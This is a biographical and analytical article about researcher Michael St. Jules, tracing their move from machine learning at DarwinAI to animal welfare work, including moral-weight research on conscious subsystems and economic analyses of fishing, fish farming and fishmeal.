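# Michael St. Jules: career, research and writing on animal welfare

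## From machine learning to animal welfare research

Michael St. Jules is a researcher and writer on animal welfare and ethics who trained in computational mathematics and first worked in machine learning. Readers are most likely to come across St. Jules on the EA Forum, the main public site for posts and comments in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. St. Jules has 12,670 "karma" points there, a score based on readers' votes. Between late February 2024 and early January 2025, they published nineteen posts under their own name, on topics as different as the live fish that Chinese farms feed to mandarin fish and the ethics of extinction.

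St. Jules's name also appears on work from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that started in 2018 and covers animal welfare, global health, AI and other causes. Much of St. Jules's writing there and on the Forum deals with moral weight, or how much one kind of being's welfare counts against another's when someone has to divide resources between them. On their Forum profile, St. Jules also lists interests in philosophy of mind, decision theory and the indirect effects of human action on wild animals, and mentions economic modelling.

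### Into machine learning and out again

In an EA Forum discussion about whether working at an EA organisation does more good than earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income), St. Jules explained how they came to work at DarwinAI, a machine learning company. They said circumstances had largely decided it. After applying unsuccessfully for internships at some EA organisations, they took a master's degree in computational mathematics, then worked part-time in a machine learning lab at the university while looking for a full-time job. They also applied unsuccessfully for AI internships at the big technology companies. They had no industry experience, but DarwinAI hired them because they already worked for two of its cofounders at the lab.

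Machine learning was St. Jules's second choice. Before starting the master's, St. Jules had tried to join EA organisations, and the later move to animal welfare was partly a return to that plan.

The university with the lab was almost certainly Waterloo, in Ontario. *MicronNet* (Wong, Shafiee and St. Jules, 2018) lists two affiliations for St. Jules, the Waterloo Artificial Intelligence Institute and DarwinAI. Wong and Shafiee founded DarwinAI, and the University of Waterloo names Alexander Wong as co-director of its Vision and Image Processing group, so that group is probably the lab. It is less certain that St. Jules did their master's at Waterloo. Waterloo offers a research degree in computational mathematics, and St. Jules wrote of "the university" as if the degree and the lab job were at the same one, but did not name it.

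According to Invest Ontario, the province's investment agency, Wong and Mohammad Javad Shafiee founded DarwinAI after seeing how hard it was for an average business to build, maintain and understand neural networks. The company used AI to design networks that were easier to explain and small enough to run on phones, watches and cars.

St. Jules's two papers from the period fit that description closely. MicronNet is a network that recognises traffic signs on small, cheap processors. Wong and colleagues chose the number and size of filters in each layer to minimise the total number of parameters while keeping accuracy at or above 98.5%. The resulting network had about 510,000 parameters and took up about one megabyte. It correctly classified 98.9% of the test images in a German benchmark, compared with 98.8% for people and 99.7% for the most accurate rival, which had 14 million parameters.

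The other paper, *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?* (Lin, Shafiee and colleagues, 2019), tested methods for explaining an image classifier's decisions. These methods usually highlight the part of the picture that supposedly drove the decision, and people judge by eye whether the highlight looks sensible. Lin and colleagues instead removed the highlighted part and ran the classifier again. The explanation passed if the classifier gave a different answer or if its confidence fell to half or less. On 410 images, the weakest of four methods, LIME, passed about 38% of the time and the strongest, GSInquire, about 76%.

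That second paper dates from October 2019 and lists DarwinAI as St. Jules's only affiliation. In the Forum discussion, St. Jules wrote of going "back" to deep learning as a fallback, and another participant mentioned that the charity evaluator GiveWell had just chosen a managing director who would start in July 2020. The exchange therefore took place in late 2019 or the first half of 2020. St. Jules had an active Forum account by then, having opened a page for short comments, *MichaelStJules's Quick takes*, on 24 October 2019 (St. Jules, 2019).

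By the time of the exchange, they were trying to move into animal advocacy research. They were reading existing studies, offering to review new ones before publication, applying for internships and jobs, and studying more economics and statistics. They thought EA organisations were weak on causal inference from observational data, which means working out what caused what without an experiment. If animal research did not work out, their next choice was quantitative finance, followed by deep learning in industry. They were also considering graduate school in economics or in philosophy, where they would have worked on population ethics, suffering-focused views and consciousness.

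The other user asked why St. Jules had chosen animal welfare when the movement's best-known career advisers were recommending AI safety and general research for grantmakers. The choice was partly moral, as St. Jules held a suffering-focused ethic, which gives special priority to preventing suffering. St. Jules also had reservations about the projects recommended by longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They could not trust the predictions behind these projects, or the cost-effectiveness estimates built on those predictions, because the projects yield so little feedback. St. Jules was more open to persuasion about work on preventing extreme suffering in the future, so distance in time was not itself the objection.

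The last reason was that St. Jules no longer enjoyed programming very much and leaned against a job that was almost entirely programming. They did like reading and research, so they still considered AI research and finance, even though both involve programming.

### A donation against a research job

These reasons explained St. Jules's choice of cause, but not whether to work in the field or fund it. The other user pressed this point by asking about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if you hadn't taken the job. St. Jules admitted to not having done an explicit calculation, then did a rough one on the spot.

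St. Jules estimated that effective altruist animal advocacy had more than $20 million a year to spend, most of it from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. With luck, they could add $200,000 a year, about 1%, by earning to give. As a researcher, they could instead influence how the existing money was spent. Campaigns to change how companies treat animals were taking perhaps more than a fifth of the field's resources, and good evidence on whether they work could change that share considerably. St. Jules put the number of people doing this kind of statistical work at about four full-time equivalents, made up of researchers at Humane League Labs, a research group within animal advocacy, and economists studying reforms in California. They guessed that one more researcher could, in expectation, move over 1% of the field's money to uses twice as cost-effective, which seemed better than donating $200,000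 a year.

Whether it does depends on the word "over". Let *F* be the field's yearly funding, *s* the share that the research moves, and *k* the cost-effectiveness of the new use relative to the old one. Measured in dollars of ordinary spending, the research is worth

*s* × *F* × (*k* − 1).

The subtraction accounts for the good the money was already doing. If exactly 1% of $20 million moves to uses twice as good, the gain is 0.01 × $20 million × (2 − 1), or $200,000, and the two careers tie. Each row below changes one assumption from that starting point.

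| Assumption | Gain from research | Value of the donation |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% moves, to uses twice as good | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 2% moves | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| The new uses are three times as good | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Half of the 1% would have moved anyway | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| The donor also gives to the uses that are twice as good | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| The donor can spare only $50,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |

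The last row may be the most realistic. Earlier in the discussion, $200,000 had come up as the amount that roughly the top tenth of engineers at the largest technology companies could donate each year after about five years. St. Jules had just said that they doubted they would work hard enough at programming to *earn* $200,000 a year, let alone donate it, so by their own account, using that figure was generous to earning to give. If $50,000 was a closer estimate of what they could donate, research that moved 0.25% of the field's money would have matched it.

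Other omissions have the opposite effect. If an animal charity pays the researcher's salary, the money comes out of the same $20 million, and a salary of $50,000 would raise the break-even share from 1% to 1.25%. A donor who follows the evidence can also double the value of a gift by giving directly to the better uses, though somebody has to produce that evidence first.

The result depends on two numbers, the share of funding moved and the factor of two. St. Jules presented both as guesses and cited no past case in which a study had moved grants by a known amount. If corporate campaigns received $4 million a year, the new researcher would have had to redirect 5% of that budget every year to shift $200,000. That is plausible because one foundation supplied most of the field's money, so persuading a single grantmaker could be enough. If the foundation was not persuaded, the research would have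 very little effect.

The fourth row accounts for replaceability. St. Jules meant the 1% to be net of whatever others would have done anyway, so the guess already assumes that few others could do the work. The other user doubted such judgements in general, and pointed to hiring rounds at EA organisations that had drawn many more good candidates than there were posts. To show how much replaceability can change an estimate, they cited a GiveWell employee who had once valued their own work at $244,000 after guessing a replaceability factor of 10%. Without that factor, the figure would have been about $2.4 million.

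St. Jules's reply was specifically about econometrics, the use of statistics on economic data. They thought people with this skill were hard to replace in animal advocacy at the time. The hiring rounds do not refute this, because they were mostly for general researchers. But St. Jules was still studying econometrics, and a person who has yet to learn a scarce skill is not yet hard to replace. The calculation is best read as a case for becoming an econometrician in a field that had about four of them. It seems a sound enough reason to get started, but its estimate of what one particular applicant would achieve could easily be several times too high or too low.

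### Displacement chains

The other user mentioned picking up the phrase "displacement chain" from *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a Forum post St. Jules had recently written. The post argues that people with unusual priorities have more reason to earn to give than the standard advice suggests.

The post first compares working at a charity with earning to give. If you take a charity job, your impact is what you do there minus what the runner-up would have done. If you take a well-paid job and donate, your impact is your donations minus those of whoever would otherwise have had the job, who would probably have given little. When the charity job is competitive, your impact from taking it is small, while your impact from donating looks large. But if this were the whole truth, every effective altruist should earn to give, and nobody would be left to work out where the money should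 go.

What the simple comparison leaves out is that A does not vanish. A takes another position, R, and pushes out C, who takes S and pushes out D. The full effect of your taking the job is a sum:

(you in P − A in P) + (A in R − C in R) + (C in S − D in S) + …

A displaced altruist somewhere along the chain may start earning to give, or may fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, and this may well be the largest effect in the total. Industry jobs also set off chains, but the people in them are less altruistic on average, so the effects are smaller. Counting all these effects brings the charity job and the donations closer in value.

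The post adds that people further down the chain will share your priorities less, because they regress towards the average of the community. Suppose one effective altruist in ten shares your top cause. After enough links, you should value a displaced person's work at at least a tenth of its face value, and perhaps not much more. If that person does work worth 100 units to their own favourite cause, you would expect about 10 units for yours, whereas a direct donation worth 100 units keeps its full value.

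A person with minority priorities should therefore prefer earning to give or "extra" positions that would otherwise go unfilled, because most of the good from these options comes in the first term. The argument is strongest against cause-neutral jobs, such as community-building or general research on which causes to prioritise, where the other applicants may care about quite different things. The post makes exceptions for people whose priorities match the community's, those who value cause-neutral work for its own sake or want the experience, and anyone who would do the job far better than the person displaced. It also considers applying to organisations whose causes you like least in order to push their staff towards yours, but rejects this as probably ineffective and impossible without deceiving the employer.

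A commenter on *Replaceability with differing priorities* raised two objections. The first was that donations displace people too, because if you fill much of a charity's funding gap, other donors may give to causes you care about less. St. Jules agreed, but thought the effect negligible in causes that were still short of funds, including animal welfare. He may have underestimated it for a field that depended so heavily on one foundation, since a large funder can see a gap close and adjust its own grants. The second objection was that a multiplier of one tenth was too low, because people who apply for the same job as you probably have similar second choices. St. Jules conceded that this might be true of the first person displaced, but kept the discount for later links in the chain. The concession matters most for jobs at animal charities, where most of the other applicants already care about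 animals, so the argument is strongest against the cause-neutral posts.

St. Jules said that writing the post and the Forum exchange had made them take earning to give more seriously. The rough calculation still pointed to research, which is consistent with the post if the econometrics work was an "extra" position in the post's sense, meaning work nobody else was about to do. St. Jules later went into research at Rethink Priorities. They do not appear to have said publicly how they first came to effective altruism and animal welfare, or whether they studied, interned or volunteered between this exchange and that job.

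## Research at Rethink Priorities on minds and moral weights

The byline of *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, a 2023 report by Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, lists St. Jules as an Associate Researcher at Rethink Priorities. Their Rethink Priorities profile lists that report and one other, on whether insect farms can displace fishmeal, but gives no job title or dates. St. Jules had left by 7 October 2024, when they began a comment on Trammell's *Experience size* (2024), an essay about whether some minds have larger experiences than others, with "While I was at RP".

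The dates when St. Jules joined and left Rethink Priorities are not public. St. Jules is missing from its list of people hired in 2022 and from a copy of its team page archived in April 2024, but people can be missing from such pages for many reasons, so neither absence establishes a date. St. Jules does not appear to have named a later employer, and their Forum profile did not mention one in June 2026.

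The 2023 report was part of the Moral Weight Project, which ran from May 2021 to October 2022 and studied how to divide resources between species. Its researchers assumed hedonism, the view that only experiences that feel good or bad affect a being's welfare. They also counted equal amounts of welfare equally, whoever has them. On those assumptions, a human could outweigh a chicken, for example, by feeling pain more intensely or by having a brain that contains more subjects who feel it.

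That second possibility is the Conscious Subsystems Hypothesis, the claim that a brain contains parts with conscious experiences that the reporting subject cannot access. St. Jules assessed arguments about it, including one of his own, with Bob Fischer, a philosopher at Texas State University and a senior research manager on the project, and Adam Shriver, an academic collaborator.

### The 2020 post on theories of consciousness

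In May 2020, St. Jules argued in *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism* that the leading scientific theories of consciousness cannot rule out panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature, including in things that are not alive. St. Jules did not claim that panpsychism is true. They had spent one or two weeks on the research and had almost no formal study of the subject. They were confident of the general conclusion but not of their account of each theory.

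The method was to take a feature that some theory treats as necessary for consciousness and look for the simplest thing that has it. Recurrent processing theory, for example, requires signals that loop back to where they started. Two neurons that excite each other form such a loop. Even an electron takes part in one, because it influences other particles, which influence it in turn. St. Jules credited this point to Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in very simple systems. A defender of the theory could demand longer loops or more neurons, but would have to explain why slightly shorter loops or slightly fewer neurons would not be enough.

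The paper makes the same argument about global workspace theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts its content to a wide array of subsystems. But a broadcast is global only relative to a particular system. If a brain region sends a signal to all of its own parts and no further, the broadcast is global relative to that region, though local relative to the whole brain. Unless reaching the whole brain is special in some way, the region should count as conscious too.

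Tomasik asked in the comments whether this was a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. Most people would not call a table's leg a table, for example. St. Jules replied that the difference is one of degree, and that the theories do not yet specify a precise property that large systems have and small ones lack entirely. That seems fair given the theories as they stand, but the small systems could still be conscious only to a tiny degree, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted to count each of them as a full subject.

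### From the theories to a count of subjects

Fischer and colleagues set out the case for the hypothesis as an argument with two premises:

1. Some subsystems of a brain would be conscious if they operated on their own.
2. A subsystem that would be conscious on its own is still conscious when it is part of a larger conscious system.

It follows that some subsystems of a brain are conscious. St. Jules's post supports the claim about isolated subsystems, as does a comparison by the researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman thinks human brains contain many subsystems at least as complex as an insect's brain, so if an insect might be conscious, those subsystems might be too.

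The claim about larger systems draws on a 1978 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. He imagined the people of China using radios to copy the workings of one human brain for an hour. According to functionalism, mental states are defined by their roles in a system, so the whole network would have a mind like a person's. Its members would also stay conscious, so one mind would consist of a billion others. Block thought this absurd and meant it as a reason to reject functionalism. Some theorists have since added rules against one conscious system containing another. Others, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, accept the strange result, so they have little reason to deny that a conscious brain could have conscious parts.

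Few people would call either premise likely. The difficulty is that the hypothesis can matter even at low probabilities. Let *N* be the number of subjects in a brain if the hypothesis is true, and *p* the joint credence, meaning the probability you give to everything the hypothesis needs. If it is false, there is one subject. The expected number is therefore *pN* + (1 − *p*), or

1 + *p*(*N* − 1).

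A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's about 220 million. If every 220 million neurons make one subject, a human has roughly 400 subjects and a chicken has one. A credence of 0.2 in each premise gives *p* = 0.04. Someone who thinks the argument is 96% likely to fail should therefore still expect a human to have about 17 subjects (1 + 0.04 × 399), compared with one in a chicken.

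Some mature insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons, so the units could be much smaller. A human brain divides into 8.6 million units of 10,000 neurons, and a chicken's into 22,000. Using units this small requires a third credence, that systems of this size can be conscious.

| Neurons per subsystem | Joint credence | Subjects per human | Subjects per chicken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 17 | 1 | 17 |
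| 10,000 | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 | 1,076 | 3.75 | 287 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 | 68,801 | 177 | 389 |

Fischer and colleagues compare the 1,076 with a single insect. The chicken figure in that row comes from the same formula.

The joint credence in the last row is 64 times the one above it, but the ratio between humans and chickens rises only from 287 to 389. The ratio cannot exceed 391, the ratio of the neuron counts, because whatever multiplies the number of subjects in a human brain also multiplies the number in a chicken's. It gets close to that limit even at low joint credences. With 10,000-neuron subsystems, a joint credence of one in 22,000 is enough to reach half the limit.

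These sums also assume that the subsystems have experiences that feel good or bad, and that their welfare rises and falls with that of the subject who reports. Without that link, nobody can tell whether relieving your headache helps or harms the subsystems, and their welfare cancels out in expectation. Fischer and colleagues suspect that the link may not exist, since evolution cannot select for a feeling that has no effect on behaviour. But giving each assumption a credence of 0.2 would still leave about 2,750 expected subjects in a human and eight in a chicken, a ratio of more than 300.

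### Why the authors advise against acting on it

Several people in effective altruism had suggested that the hypothesis was a reason to favour humans over animals. Fischer and colleagues reply that even if it is true, it probably does not favour humans enough to put global health charities ahead of corporate campaigns for chickens. Open Philanthropy once estimated that if a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a human's, these campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. Two newer models, using the same equal weights, give multiples of roughly 5,000 and 30,000 to 45,000. Even with the lowest of these estimates and the largest human advantage, a factor of 391, the campaigns do about 13 times as much good per dollar.

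If that estimate is ten times too high, they are only narrowly ahead, 500 to 391. The authors had not investigated the newer models and did not necessarily endorse them. The argument also depends on starting from equal weights. If someone thinks, for other reasons, that a chicken feels a hundredth as much as a human, they would start with a factor of 50 in the chickens' favour, and the hypothesis could reverse the ranking.

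Small invertebrates would gain more than humans. An insect counts only if 10,000 neurons are enough for consciousness. A 10,000-neuron piece of a human brain counts only if that is true and both premises of the argument are also true. If all three credences are 0.2, a given number of neurons contains 25 times as many expected subjects in insects as in a human brain. Fischer and colleagues cite an estimate of 20 quadrillion living ants. At a credence of 0.2, that makes 4 quadrillion expected subjects, compared with about 550 trillion in the brains of eight billion people. The practical implications depend on how many invertebrates we can help, and how much. Fischer and colleagues advise those who favour permissive theories of consciousness to spend far more on finding out.

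They also observe that if most of the value of the far future lies in digital minds, and those minds might have even more conscious subsystems than humans, the hypothesis gives people who already lean towards longtermism a reason to favour it more strongly.

Fischer and colleagues also argue that the hypothesis is very unlikely. Most scientific work on consciousness looks for neural correlates, the conditions in a brain that reliably accompany people's reports of experience. An explanatory theory is much more ambitious because it tries to explain why there is any experience at all. Evidence that loops of activity accompany reported experience in humans is about creatures that can report, so it does not show that everything with a loop has experiences. They illustrate the mistake with the argument that electrons are conscious because they take part in loops, and they cite Tomasik and St. Jules's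 2020 post for the comparison.

St. Jules supplied an argument for the hypothesis and then co-wrote a report that uses part of the same post as an example of a category error. They had already publicly changed their mind by then. In a note added to the post on 1 October 2022, they said that they had overextended some of the theories, and that global workspace theory is better understood as a description of neural correlates in humans. They said this also counts against the theories. That is a reasonable point, because a theory that only tracks human reports cannot settle whether a piece of cortex is conscious. The objection therefore removes a reason to believe the hypothesis but is not evidence that it is false.

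A fruit fly has about 200,000 neurons, and a human brain has more than 400,000 times as many. But on standard functionalism, having enough neurons does not make a system conscious. Its states must also have the right relationships to the senses, to other mental states and to behaviour. Evolution shaped each part of a human brain to contribute to the whole, not to keep an animal alive on its own as a fly's brain does, so there is no reason to expect the human brain to contain thousands of working equivalents of a fly's. The extra neurons more plausibly provide sharper senses and finer categories.

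Some functions that pain may depend on, such as selective attention, are ones a brain seems to perform only once or a few times at any moment. The pain of rejection, for instance, depends on a high-level representation of what has happened, and a brain probably holds few of those at a time. There is some evidence that physical pain relies on similar brain regions. The argument is fairly persuasive, but it depends on which functions pain requires, and nobody knows that yet.

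The report's three authors share credit for writing it and do not say who wrote which part. It also draws on earlier work by David Mathers. St. Jules probably contributed to the passage about functions that occur only a few times per brain, since in 2024 they said it was the reason for scepticism they would highlight and mentioned a related unpublished idea of their own.

Even a credence of one in 22,000 in the hypothesis gives humans a large advantage over chickens if one simply maximises expected value, so Fischer and colleagues also argue against doing that here. A new argument could change the credences a lot, and there may never be an experiment that settles the matter. It is also easy to invent theories with the opposite implication, such as that small brains feel the most intense pain because they cannot dampen it. Fischer and colleagues suggest treating different types of brain neutrally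 for now, or at least limiting the share of resources that depends on the hypothesis. Much of their practical advice depends on their case against simply maximising expected value, so a reader who maximises expected value even at very small probabilities could accept everything they say about functionalism and still reject the advice.

### Overlapping subsystems and divided brains

The figures in the report assume that conscious subsystems do not overlap. The philosopher Luke Roelofs, whose thesis *Combining Minds* is about how conscious parts could make up a conscious whole, objected to this in the Forum comments. If something can be conscious while part of a larger conscious system, Roelofs saw no good reason why two such things could not share neurons, which would make it very hard to say how many there are.

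In a toy example, any ten modules of a brain are enough for a conscious subject. A brain with 20 modules then contains two subjects if they cannot overlap, and 184,756 if they can overlap without limit, which is the number of ways to choose ten modules from 20. A brain with 40 modules contains four subjects without overlap and almost 848 million with it. With unlimited overlap, doubling the size of the brain therefore multiplies the number of subjects by more than 4,500, and the limit of 391 no longer holds for the chicken.

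A co-author, probably St. Jules, replied that Roelofs was right about overlap and that the report had left it out to stay short and simple. Speaking only for themself, they said they would treat how much overlap to allow as partly a normative question, and that people can weight the possible answers differently, as they do with moral views. One possible rule is that if A, B and their combination are all conscious, you may count any two but not all three. Another is that each neuron can help to identify only one subject, even if it contributes to several. They thought reasonable rules of this kind would keep the number of subjects at most roughly proportional to the number of neurons.

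They wanted such rules because, without them, ordinary people could differ enormously in expected moral weight, and helping whales or elephants might be better than helping humans. They found this very counterintuitive, but admitted that the intuition largely depended on there not being such huge differences in the number of subjects, which makes the reasoning somewhat circular. Proportionality to neurons is an assumption about how to count rather than a finding from neuroscience.

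Another commenter imagined a single neuron called Fred and asked why, if you would still be conscious without it, the rest of your brain isn't a conscious thing right now. An author, again probably St. Jules and again speaking only for themself, replied that the rest of the brain is conscious, but that it overlaps so much with the whole brain that counting both would be double counting. This view is more sympathetic to conscious subsystems than anything in the report's conclusion.

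Roelofs also pointed out that the two halves of the brain are much better candidates for consciousness than small groups of neurons. Patients can still report being conscious after surgeons remove one hemisphere, so no theory is needed to show that half a brain can be enough. What remains is a hemisphere together with the midbrain, so the two candidates in an intact brain would share the midbrain. In *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, Blackmon (2016) had similarly argued from such operations that if minds depend only on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains, then a typical human brain hosts many minds at once.

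The author replied that one or two extra subjects, or even a doubling or tripling, would hardly change priorities between species, and that the report was about claims of very large gaps. The reply is right about priorities, but it doesn't refute the case for at least a few hidden subjects.

The reply also promised a separate report on the unity of consciousness, which Joe Gottlieb, a philosopher at Texas Tech University, wrote for the same project. Gottlieb assumed that each animal is one subject unless there was positive evidence of more. He gave a credence of up to 0.1 to the idea that a split-brain patient, whose main connection between the hemispheres has been surgically cut, is more than one subject. He gave at most 0.025 to the idea that an octopus has nine subjects, one in its central brain and one in each arm. Severed octopus arms flinch from a pin, but people with complete spinal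 cord injuries also withdraw limbs in which they feel nothing. In the formula above, Gottlieb's figures give at most 1.1 expected subjects per split-brain patient and 1.2 per octopus. Gottlieb and Fischer later addressed the question in a journal article, *Counting subjects* (2024).

### Size of experience and number of neurons

The comment in which St. Jules mentioned having left Rethink Priorities was about a related idea from Trammell, who proposes that a bigger brain may have one larger experience, much as your visual field grows when you open a closed eye, and that pain across a larger experience matters more. Trammell and Fischer had disagreed about what this means for split-brain patients. According to Trammell, Fischer held that putting such a patient in an ice bath is about 1.98 times as bad as doing so to someone with an intact brain, because two people now suffer almost fully.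 Trammell guessed 0.99 times, because each of the two feels only half the body.

St. Jules thought some of the report's arguments also applied to Trammell's proposal. They knew of no scientific evidence that a brain has very many separate pleasant or unpleasant components at once, and thought it would be wasteful for a brain to produce one for each location when the senses already record where things are. The same brain structures also seem to be involved in physical pain, empathy for someone else's pain and the pain of rejection, which may have no location. If so, St. Jules did not expect the size of experiences to differ much between animals in the way that matters for welfare.

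St. Jules has nevertheless kept conscious subsystems and experience size in their own estimates. In a comment about nematodes, posted on the Forum by December 2025, they wrote that anyone who gives weight to these worms should also consider both ideas. A nematode has about 302 neurons, compared with about 200 million in a chicken and 3 billion in a cow. If 302 neurons can produce a feeling once, a chicken's brain might do so many thousands of times over. On credences that St. Jules finds plausible, expected moral weight is roughly proportional to neuron count, and they cited the calculation in the 2023 report as an illustration. This is compatible with their scepticism, since an unlikely hypothesis can still dominate an average when it involves numbers this large. They added that nematodes and other wild invertebrates could still matter a lot even on that weighting.

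## Economic research on fishing, fish farming and insect farming

St. Jules returned to an early interest in economics in a series of EA Forum posts on fishing and fish farming, published between April and November 2024. The posts use textbook models and other people's data to examine what happens to animals when people eat less fish or governments manage fisheries better. In three of them St. Jules thanks Saulius Šimčikas, who had supervised an earlier, unpublished project.

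### When weaker demand means a bigger catch

A fish stock grows fastest at a middling size. A very small stock has few fish to breed, and a very large one runs out of food and space. In the standard model, an unfished stock settles at a size *K*, and *r* is the yearly rate at which a small stock grows. If fishers take a fraction *F* of the stock each year, it settles at *K*(1 − *F*/*r*), and

catch = *F* × *K*(1 − *F*/*r*).

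As an illustration with invented numbers, let *K* be 1,000 tonnes and *r* be 0.4.

| Fishing rate *F* | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 750 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 250 | 75 |
| 0.35 | 125 | 44 |

Suppose people buy less fish, the price drops, some boats stop going out, and *F* falls from 0.3 to 0.2. In the first year, the catch falls from 75 tonnes to 50 because fishers take a smaller share of the same stock. But the fish they leave behind breed, and the yearly catch eventually rises to 100 tonnes. If *F* were already 0.2, a cut to 0.1 would instead lower the yearly catch from 100 tonnes to 75.

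In this example, the yearly catch passes its old level in the seventh year, but the total landed since the cut doesn't reach what it would have been without the cut until about the fourteenth. Species that breed faster recover sooner.

In *The responsiveness of aquatic animal supply* (St. Jules, 2024), the analysis starts from prices. The elasticity of supply, *e*ₛ, is the percentage change in production when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of demand, *e*ᴅ, is the same thing for what people want to buy. In a simple market with one product, a small shift in demand changes production by roughly the size of the shift times

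*e*ₛ / (*e*ₛ − *e*ᴅ).

The table applies this to supply estimates that St. Jules collected. It assumes campaigners remove 100 tonnes of demand and that *e*ᴅ is −1, a round number chosen for the example.

| Product | *e*ₛ | Change in production (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian farmed salmon | 1.5 | −60 |
| Wild whiting, North Sea | 0.17 | −15 |
| All wild catch, as the World Bank modelled it | 0 | 0 |
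| Wild anchovy, Vietnam (weakest response) | −0.14 | +16 |
| Wild anchovy, Vietnam (strongest response) | −0.48 | +92 |

The result in the last row is sensitive to the value of *e*ᴅ. If *e*ᴅ were −0.5, the same formula would predict 2,400 extra tonnes of anchovy. St. Jules warns that the model breaks down when the two elasticities are nearly equal. They also found few estimates for wild fish, and suspected that one set, with values as high as 500, was wrong.

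With so little direct evidence, the argument depends mostly on the state of fish stocks. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), more stocks are overfished than underfished, which suggests that lower demand would tend to raise the catch. But overfished stocks make up a smaller share of the catch than of the number of stocks. Where fishers are already filling a quota, a small fall in price does not change the catch. Peru sets quotas for anchoveta, a small fish used mostly in animal feed. Mood and Brooke (2024), in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, put the world's wild catch at 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish a year, 28% of them anchoveta.

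EPIC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, reports that about half of the American stocks that critics call underfished are lightly fished mainly for economic reasons, such as too few buyers. For these stocks, lower demand should reduce the catch, as one would ordinarily expect.

St. Jules tentatively thinks that cutting demand is slightly more likely to raise the catch than to lower it over the next 10 to 20 years, and slightly more likely to lower it after that, once richer governments have ended most overfishing. He seems right to claim only a slight difference. For a slow-growing stock like the one in the example, the first prediction holds only for the yearly catch, because the cumulative catch would stay lower for more than a decade.

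St. Jules is more confident about fishery management. Governments usually limit nets, seasons and fleets to keep the long-run catch high. St. Jules compares supporting such rules to persuading a cattle rancher to keep more animals for breeding so there are more to slaughter later. Rules strict enough to lower the long-run catch have little political support, and milder rules enrich the industry that would fight stricter ones. Brian Tomasik had made a related argument in *Should Fishing Opponents Be Happy about Overfishing?*, where he shows that, in the basic model, taking an extra fish from a stock at or below half its natural size never increases the long-run catch.

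A commenter on St. Jules's post extended the point to any harmful industry that damages its own future profits. The commenter made an exception for people who care about species or ecosystems, because a population that dies out can't recover.

### Which animals gain and which lose

St. Jules is concerned with how the animals' lives go and doesn't treat harm as worse because humans cause it. The number of fish alive may therefore matter more to St. Jules than the number caught, although anyone who thinks harm by humans is especially wrong would see a bigger catch as bad. In the example above, cutting fishing adds 25 tonnes to the yearly catch but 250 tonnes to the living stock.

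More fish also means less of whatever they eat. Anchoveta eat krill and copepods, both tiny crustaceans, so fishing for anchoveta probably leaves fewer anchoveta and more of their prey. Whether that is good depends on whether the animals have lives worth living. If both groups do, having fewer anchoveta is bad and having more prey is good. If both have bad lives, the reverse is true. The two effects agree only if one group has good lives and the other bad.

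Even someone who takes a suffering-focused view and assumes that nearly all wild sea animals have bad lives has to weigh fewer anchoveta against more krill, and then consider the effect on the krill's prey. Krill eat some copepods, so more krill could mean fewer copepods, although St. Jules guesses that copepods increase as well.

The evidence on these chains is mixed. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Eger and Baum found that marine predators cut the numbers of plant-eaters below them by a factor of two to five. But Hilborn and colleagues found in 2017 that simple models often overstate how much fishing for prey species harms their predators, partly because predators tend to eat small fish that nets miss.

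In *Which animals are most affected by fishing?* (2024), St. Jules argues that the largest effects, weighted by moral importance, are probably on copepods, on krill and similar crustaceans, on open-water shrimp, or on fish, especially the small ones that larger fish eat. Their best guess is that fishing has increased the total number of fish, because people have removed so many of the predators. If so, ending all fishing would probably leave fewer fish in the sea. For the crustaceans, they couldn't guess whether fishing has increased or decreased their numbers.

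St. Jules concluded that they were clueless about the overall effect on wild sea animals in the near term, and recommended against work meant to reduce or increase fishing. They thought the most useful next step was for academics or think tanks to run existing ecosystem models on the specific changes that campaigners want. Tomasik had also found the net effect extremely unclear in an earlier survey on his site Reducing Suffering, but still thought people who buy fish might do best to choose overfished species.

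One commenter concluded instead that advocates should improve the treatment of the animals fisheries kill. This seems a good reply, since killing fish less painfully on deck needn't change how many are in the sea. But better treatment does nothing for the animals that fishing affects indirectly, and St. Jules was most unsure about those.

Another commenter, Nithin Ravi, asked whether campaigns against fish farming could backfire too. St. Jules thought they could, because farming of any kind takes land for crops or pasture, which tends to reduce the number of wild insects. Less farming could therefore mean more insects with bad lives. Cutting shrimp farming in particular seemed good for farmed animals and wild land animals taken together, provided shrimp are given enough moral weight, but St. Jules said this was based on unpublished calculations that needed more review.

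### Fishmeal and shrimp

*Fishing-aquaculture substitution and aquafeeds* (St. Jules, 2024) examines how fishing and fish farming compete for customers while farms also depend on fishing for feed. About half of all wild-caught fish, by number, become feed, mostly as fishmeal, a protein-rich powder made from dried fish. Catching more fish for feed, or finding a good substitute for fishmeal, therefore probably increases fish farming. Several economic models predict this, including one in which farms need 50% or 95% less fishmeal and fish oil per animal.

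This complicates the case for promoting plant-based feed to spare wild fish. Fishmeal makes up about 12% of the diet of farmed shrimp, compared with 1% to 3% for tilapia, carp and catfish, so cheaper substitutes could shift production towards shrimp. Because shrimp are small, the number of animals farmed could rise even if the total weight of farmed seafood stayed the same. Farms already kill around 440 billion shrimp a year. On the other hand, plant-based feed would compete with farmed insects, and a tonne of insects contains far more animals than a tonne of shrimp.

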